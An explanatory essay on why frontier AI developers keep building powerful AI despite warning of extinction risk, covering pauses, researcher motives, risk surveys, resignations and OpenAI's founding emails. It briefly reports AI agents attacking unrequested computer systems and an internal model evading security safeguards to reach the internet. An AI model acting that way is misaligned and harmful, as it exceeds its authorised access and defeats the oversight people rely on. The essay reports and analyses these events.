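# Why AI developers build powerful AI, and why the work is hard to stop

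## Who builds frontier AI, and what stopping would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. Today these models include the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies do this work, and people in the field call them labs, although most are now large businesses or divisions of larger ones. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, Elon Musk's AI company) and Meta also train large models in the United States. Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

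Several people who run these labs have warned that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and two co-founders of xAI. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers in the field had signed.

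They kept building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) described an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay, and another, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. In late November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

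The early record is hard to reconcile with some critics' suspicion that the warnings are insincere. According to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, Amodei said in 2017, years before Anthropic existed, that he could see no reason in principle why an AI with general human-level abilities could not destroy humanity. If at least some of the builders mean what they say, the questions are why they carry on and whether they or anyone else could stop.

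### How a lab makes a model

A lab starts by buying or renting compute, the processing power of specialised chips, in large data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The next stage is pretraining. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. The training program feeds it a large amount of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters after each error. The model gains its basic abilities over weeks or months. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

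The result is a raw predictor, and further training makes it useful. Developers show the model good answers, then set it tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, so it learns to follow instructions, write software and work through long jobs. They also try to give it the aims and behaviour they want, which they call alignment. The company then tests the model, has its own staff use it, and releases it. Most of the leading American labs keep the parameters to themselves and sell access, so they can restrict a model or withdraw it later. Other developers publish the parameters. Anyone with enough compute can then run or alter these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them.

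Once a model is good enough at programming and research, the lab uses it to help build its successor, which then helps build the next one. This is called recursive self-improvement. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Amodei thought in November 2026 that models could not yet produce their next versions without human involvement, but might be able to in the near future.

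A lab can stop at nearly any of these points. UNN reports that by that month Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the full internal deployment of a frontier model and the general release of new frontier models, and that it had adopted a fourteen-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Each measure delays one stage while others continue.

### Four things that "stopping" can mean

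*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pretraining delay, also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A user of the forum LessWrong nevertheless posted the news under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because Amodei was rejecting a halt to AI development in general, while his company had delayed only one training run.

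Delaying a release is the mildest measure. The developer finishes a model but keeps it from some or all of the public, as OpenAI did when it limited its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A company can do this alone, or a government could order it. The legislation that Amodei proposes would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. A delay keeps criminals away from the model for a while. It does much less to slow the field, because the lab can still use the model in its own research, and it doesn't protect against harm the model causes before release. In September 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

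OpenAI responded by delaying the training of its most powerful models. A pause in this sense is a temporary stop to a defined activity, and here too the company needs nobody's consent. Anthropic's postponement is similar to a pause, but the training run it delayed had not begun.

Such a pause is only partial, and outsiders have trouble verifying it. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Its author still believes there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access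 of an employee, and regards them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities across the whole field so that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes in his September essay that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". One lab can take a small step in this direction alone, as Anthropic did with its fourteen-day wait. To slow the whole field, though, the labs would have to agree on limits. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Altman and Brockman instead want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, which is closer to capping capabilities than to slowing their growth.

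In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies asked governments for something weaker still. They wrote in a letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). As the Criminal Law Library Blog notes, the signers did not advocate a halt to research. They wanted governments to help build mechanisms for keeping future advances under human oversight. Pacing requires having the option to slow down, but a government could build all of these mechanisms and never use them.

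A halt would stop developers from building more capable AI, with no set date for resuming. No company can bring this about alone, because its rivals would continue. A legislature can impose a halt within its own borders, and Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for Congress to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A worldwide halt would hold only if at least the United States, China, and any other country that could assemble enough compute agreed to it.

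In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) takes a position between pacing and a halt. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by talks on an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the offer to slow down is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China. He favors this plan because he thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

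Much of the argument about whether AI development can be stopped is about who would have to stop. Amodei rejects stopping for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. The first reason counts against a pause by one company or country, but much less against a pause by everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. If he would not, his case rests entirely on the other two reasons, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay for his confidence about safety.

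### The field in late 2026

How much a developer or country loses by slowing down depends on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next one. Leads among the top developers are short. Berkowitz counts four labs as the biggest, and their leaders (Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis) all endorsed a slower pace on the same Saturday in September 2026. Three companies have been trading places on test scores. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch's ranking, and Google was closer behind than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. By early December, the latest frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*).

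Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has a stake in how people see those numbers, but outside estimates of the gap with China are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If these figures are right, a six-week delay could use up a good part of a lab's lead over its nearest American rival and a much smaller part of the country's lead over China.

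It is harder to say how fast the frontier is moving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The points have no everyday meaning, but Epoch gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166 in October, so even a gap of about three points is unlikely to be noise. The new record is above the earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

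METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic, made a more direct attempt. It found that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). About 80% of the acceleration could come from the growing use of AI in the research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

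OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the company's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) and poor at writing the code that serves models to users (25%), and the company still describes humans as central. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data count against the steeper forecasts, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has released less, so his argument does not directly contradict METR's finding. AI may speed up research a good deal while still failing at most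 long, messy tasks. I think it would be a mistake on either reading to plan on progress slowing down by itself.

A decision to stop building frontier AI has to overcome several groups' reasons to continue. Researchers choose to join a lab, and often believe that the work will do good. The company that hires them needs a competitive model to pay for its chips and safety teams, and its rivals are only a few months behind or ahead, which limits how long it can wait. Investors expect growth to repay their money, and since November 2026 they have included anyone who buys Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq. Governments treat the most capable models as a matter of national security. The known methods, the open-weight models already in circulation and the AI that now does part of the research would all remain if any one of these people walked away.

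## What draws researchers to the work

People who can build frontier AI have many other job options, so their reasons for choosing this work matter. Most give several reasons, and nobody can weigh these exactly. A useful test is to ask what someone with only one of these motives would do, and then check whether researchers at the labs behave that way.

### Curiosity and the hope of doing good

The best-known statement about scientific curiosity and danger comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes him as saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.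 He was explaining why he had stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, when the known design looked clumsy, he had advised against a crash programme to build one. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and his opposition faded, although the weapon was no less dangerous.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, echoed him in 2015. Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the New Yorker that the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he did research that he expected governments to abuse. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He thought then that human-level machines were decades away. According to AI Impacts, he told the Financial Times in February 2024 that he would advise governments to assume a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within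 twenty years.

Curiosity explains why researchers become absorbed in a problem, and because the labs own most of the compute, it also explains why some of them end up working there. It explains less well why people stay once they are frightened. Someone who only wanted the next discovery wouldn't wish it were harder to make, but Geoff Penington, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and "right now I kind of wish it was harder" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

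Many AI developers say they build AI mainly for its expected benefits. Amodei began as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. In 2017 he went further, saying that "not building AI isn't an option" because he doubted that civilization would survive another century or two without it. Demis Hassabis said in 2018 that he worked on AI because he expected it to be the most beneficial thing ever to happen to humanity.

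The hope of curing disease is a reason to want AI, but it doesn't settle how fast to build it. During a delay, people will die of diseases that AI might have cured, but a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too. Suppose AI would bring fifty years' worth of benefits, spread evenly. Waiting a year would lose one of those years, which is worth it if the wait lowers the chance of losing all fifty by more than about two percentage points. So a person who cares only about curing disease could favor going faster or slower, depending on how much they think waiting would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

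AI experts expect more good from AI than other people do. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected its effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 17% of American adults, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. This may be because experts know more about the technology, or because optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and the figures don't show which.

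### Standing and money

Researchers rarely say that they want to be famous, so most of the evidence about status as a motive comes from observers. The journalist Andrew Marantz, whom Ethics Unwrapped quotes, wrote that prudently choosing not to build something is "no way to get into the history books." The same article suggests that a researcher close to a result would find it hard to take six months off while a rival reached it first, which seems plausible in any competitive science.

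But status can also draw researchers away from the labs. Frontier companies publish less and less at the main conferences, so a researcher who joins one may give up some of the credit scientists usually get for papers, in return for respect from a smaller group. Leaving can also make a person famous. Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

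Money is a more visible motive. A senior employee at an AI start-up, who believed there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it, told Marantz he kept working on it because "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car." This is only one anonymous person's account.

Lab employees also receive equity, a share in the company that becomes fully theirs ("vests") after a set period. At Anthropic, the first equity vests after six months, according to Coxon. The sums can be large. In September, before the company went public, its valuation looked likely to approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Unlike a salary, equity ties an employee's savings to the company's progress, so a long pause may reduce the wealth of a researcher who argues for it.

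Coxon left just before their equity vested, which shows that money isn't researchers' only motive. But people who stay for the money have no reason to say it publicly, so public cases probably understate how much it matters.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers are also motivated by money and by the belief that somebody else would build the technology anyway. He said some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity because they regard this as the next step in evolution, and that many have said so publicly (transcript on openparliament.ca). It's hard to know how common this view is among lab researchers, and it plays little part in the reasons most of them give.

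### The wish to make it safer

Many lab researchers say they are there to reduce the danger. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the interview series, by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which he appears. This motive makes obvious sense for someone who studies how to detect a model's hidden aims, but it needs more argument when the work makes models more capable.

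The computer scientist Jeff Clune supplies that argument in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an essay from 2026. He had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on AI that improves itself. He writes that he has lost sleep over the risks for more than a decade, and he gives three reasons for going ahead. They can be set out like this:

1. Superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and spare the environment, and these benefits outweigh the risks.
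2. Humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is work to make it as safe and beneficial as possible.
3. The methods behind self-improving AI can also make AI safer, because they can search automatically for a model's weaknesses and help developers fix them.

Clune has some evidence for the claim about safety methods. He and his colleagues built Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates many different prompts meant to trick a model into misbehaving, so that developers can find its flaws before someone else does. They also built Automated Capability Discovery, which uses a model to explore what models can do and find abilities their developers hadn't expected.

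Clune's case depends mostly on his belief that self-improving AI is inevitable, which he states without arguing for it. Without that belief, he could still think that the benefits outweigh the risks, but he would have to compare building now with building later, more slowly or under stricter rules, which he doesn't do in his essay. The safety methods wouldn't justify founding a company to build self-improving AI either, because a researcher could develop them for existing models.

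Even if Clune is right that the technology is inevitable, it doesn't follow that he should work on it. An inevitable technology could still arrive in 2028 or 2045, and a well-funded new company might bring the date forward. His argument requires that his own work make the technology noticeably safer without making it arrive noticeably sooner. This is plausible for someone who only builds tests, but much less so for the co-founder of a company devoted to AI self-improvement.

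Clune, who wants the best minds on the problem, especially those who care about safety, could reply that if they all refused, only people who cared less would be left. That's a serious point, and Nanda's reason for staying is a version of it. Its strength depends on whether careful people can change what a lab does once they join.

### What researchers think of the risks

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the group published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

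Respondents to one question estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question combined, 26% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 25% or higher. These are guesses about an event with no precedent, and they cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so they shouldn't be reported as the odds of everybody dying.

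In the 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question asked about humans losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of them put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording, according to IFLScience. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from one to the next.

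Researchers disagree much more about speed. In the latest round of the survey, 34% said a faster worldwide pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the current one. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. So a researcher can take the danger seriously and still want to go faster, presumably because they expect large benefits or doubt that slowing down would help.

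The survey is a poor guide to opinion inside the labs. By its own account, it probably includes too few frontier researchers, because their companies publish little at the venues from which it drew its names. It also predates the incidents of 2026. And asking about extinction can make the subject seem more central to people's thinking than it is. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since a person can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry mostly about other things.

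More recent polls are much smaller. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced models. When asked whether AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% said this was very plausible and another 33.3% said it was somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted a complete stop included. The wording and samples of these polls differ too much from those of AI Impacts'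 survey to show a trend.

A panel of 272 specialists, including policy advisers as well as AI researchers, reached a gloomier conclusion in late 2025. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing other people's reasoning, though only 214 finished. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could be far less severe than extinction. The definition included any financial loss above $100 billion, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* points out.

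The highest estimates of extinction risk come from individual insiders. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These insiders chose to speak, which makes them a biased sample. Palisade's interviews have the same bias, because its staff approached people they knew, safety teams are heavily represented, and the group had released only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. The insiders' estimates still show that some people have built frontier AI while believing it might well kill everyone.

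### How a stake can shape a belief

Perhaps some researchers believe that AI is beneficial or inevitable because it is convenient to believe so. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people demand more evidence for conclusions they don't want to reach. In a 1987 experiment, Ziva Kunda had students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had more to lose by believing the article, found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, caffeine consumption made no such difference.

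Escalation of commitment is a related habit, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Barry Staw tested it in 1976 with 240 business students who played executives handing out a company's research money. Some students chose which division would receive the first grant, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told them how the division had done and asked them to divide another $20 million. Students who had chosen the division themselves and heard it was doing badly gave it the most, about $13 million on average.

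Both could plausibly happen in a lab. A researcher with valuable equity and ten years in the field has a lot to lose by concluding that the work should stop. Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic there "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. This is close to an insider's description of motivated reasoning, although it is one former employee's impression after four months there.

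These experiments can't show whether any particular researcher is fooling themselves, because they measured average differences between groups of students, many of whom presumably judged the evidence fairly. A person can also have a selfish reason to believe something that is true. And critics have their own reputations to protect. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that people who get attention for mild warnings about AI feel obliged to stay consistent, and grow more alarmist over time.

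Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This counts against the simplest version of the theory, that self-interest leads researchers to underestimate the danger. If that were right, senior people should worry least, since they usually have the most equity and the longest commitment. Self-interest may instead bias researchers toward believing that others would build AI anyway. Someone who is sure of that can admit that AI is extremely dangerous and still keep their job with a clear conscience.

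### The people who left

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him his vested equity. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that June. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

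That June, Kokotajlo accused OpenAI and others of buying into the "move fast and break things" approach (Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). He was supporting an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic demanded "a right to warn" the public. The signers wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was not yet regulated. Some also said they feared retaliation (The Hill quotes the letter).

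Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. But he feared the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners, and he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities, as NDTV reports.

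Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because ‘it’s happening anyway’". Clune's argument depends on this belief. The two share the same fear, but Clune thinks a worried researcher should help build the technology carefully, while Coxon thinks people who do this end up providing labor for the race.

Both men accepted a financial risk, which is strong evidence that they meant what they said. But two resignations can't show how most researchers would choose. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023, and these companies now employ thousands of people. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will on average be less worried. That gives safety researchers a good reason to stay if somebody listens to them.

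### The people who stay and ask for a slower pace

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. His name is on the list of signers that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, the day the letter came out. The list had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and all other companies together employed 18. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

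The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, gives two reasons for wanting a way to slow down. The leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, and progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition also discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signers want the US government to back an international effort.

Many of the people who signed the letter lead the work they want someone to be able to slow. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Judging by the launch-day numbers, almost no signers worked at Chinese labs, whose cooperation an international effort would need.

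Support was lower among ordinary employees. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. He took the number of employees from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. They are also a poor measure of opinion among researchers, because the companies also employ people such as salespeople and recruiters, and some people who agreed with the letter will not have signed it.

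The Decoder notes that the letter's signers disagree about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, a colleague who also signed, opposes stopping and promised to fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. They could sign the same text because it asks only for the ability to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, thought this made the letter too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

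Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been, but these people's position is at least consistent. If you believe that your lab would just fall behind if it slowed down alone, it makes sense to keep working and ask for a rule that binds everyone. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave this reason when he signed. Irving disagrees. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

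### Is the talk of danger marketing?

A more cynical explanation is that developers talk about extinction because it helps them. Ng writes in The Batch that companies that train large models have pushed for regulation that would burden their competitors, including those that publish open-weight models. Some founders have used the supposed danger to attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world would seem to be worth a lot. Warnings also bring cheap publicity and let a company present itself as the safe alternative.

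These incentives are real, and ignoring them when reading a company's statement about risk would be naive. Some lab employees agree, including Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

Still, marketing can't explain most of the evidence. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys came from conferences and journals across the field, and most of them had no frontier model to sell. Kokotajlo's warnings put his own money at risk. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote publicly that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so his statement is hard to explain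 as marketing.

Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about policies. An employee's warning can be sincere and still be useful to the company. Coxon thinks the public statements are, if anything, too mild. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he has heard the same people express fear in private (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Outsiders can't check those conversations, but if he is right, the companies are understating the danger.

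## Why founders who feared AI started companies to build it

Some worried researchers stay at AI labs because they believe somebody else will build powerful AI anyway. The same belief helped create most of the labs. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each had a founder who thought AI might be catastrophic, and all but DeepMind began partly in response to an existing lab.

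### DeepMind, and the answer to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the biggest risk of the century, a little ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google bought the company in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably a major reason OpenAI was founded.

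The thinking of OpenAI's founders is unusually well documented because Elon Musk later sued Sam Altman, and the case made their emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman said he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would receive start-up-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

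Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI couldn't be stopped, and he didn't say what Google would do wrong. A month later, he planned to build the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment" and make safety "a first-class requirement". He also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the new lab was under way. Perhaps he thought the letter would carry more weight from somebody building the technology.

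The rivalry began on the day OpenAI launched, 11 December 2015. Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He also accused this competitor of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but gave no evidence for it in the email.

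The founders feared both an AI that nobody could control and an AI that one person or company controlled completely. Starting a second lab is a sensible response to the fear of monopoly. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in a 2016 draft answer for Wired that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But a second lab doesn't obviously make an accident less likely, and it gives the first lab a reason to hurry. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, agreed that the lab should share less as it got closer to building AI, but he thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

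### The 2017 quarrel over control

By July 2017, nineteen months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever had concluded that it needed far more compute. He told Musk and Brockman that to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person), OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

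The founders agreed that donations wouldn't pay for this and that they needed a company that could take investment, but they couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied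 that discussions were over.

OpenAI (2024) published this email and others in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, so it had reason to choose emails that made him look bad. Even in these emails, Musk offered some limits on his control. He wrote that his initial control would "change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

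In early 2018, Brockman was still promising Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and he hoped its example would keep other developers honest. Musk left in February. That December, Musk said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google was 0%, "Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019.

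### Three more labs

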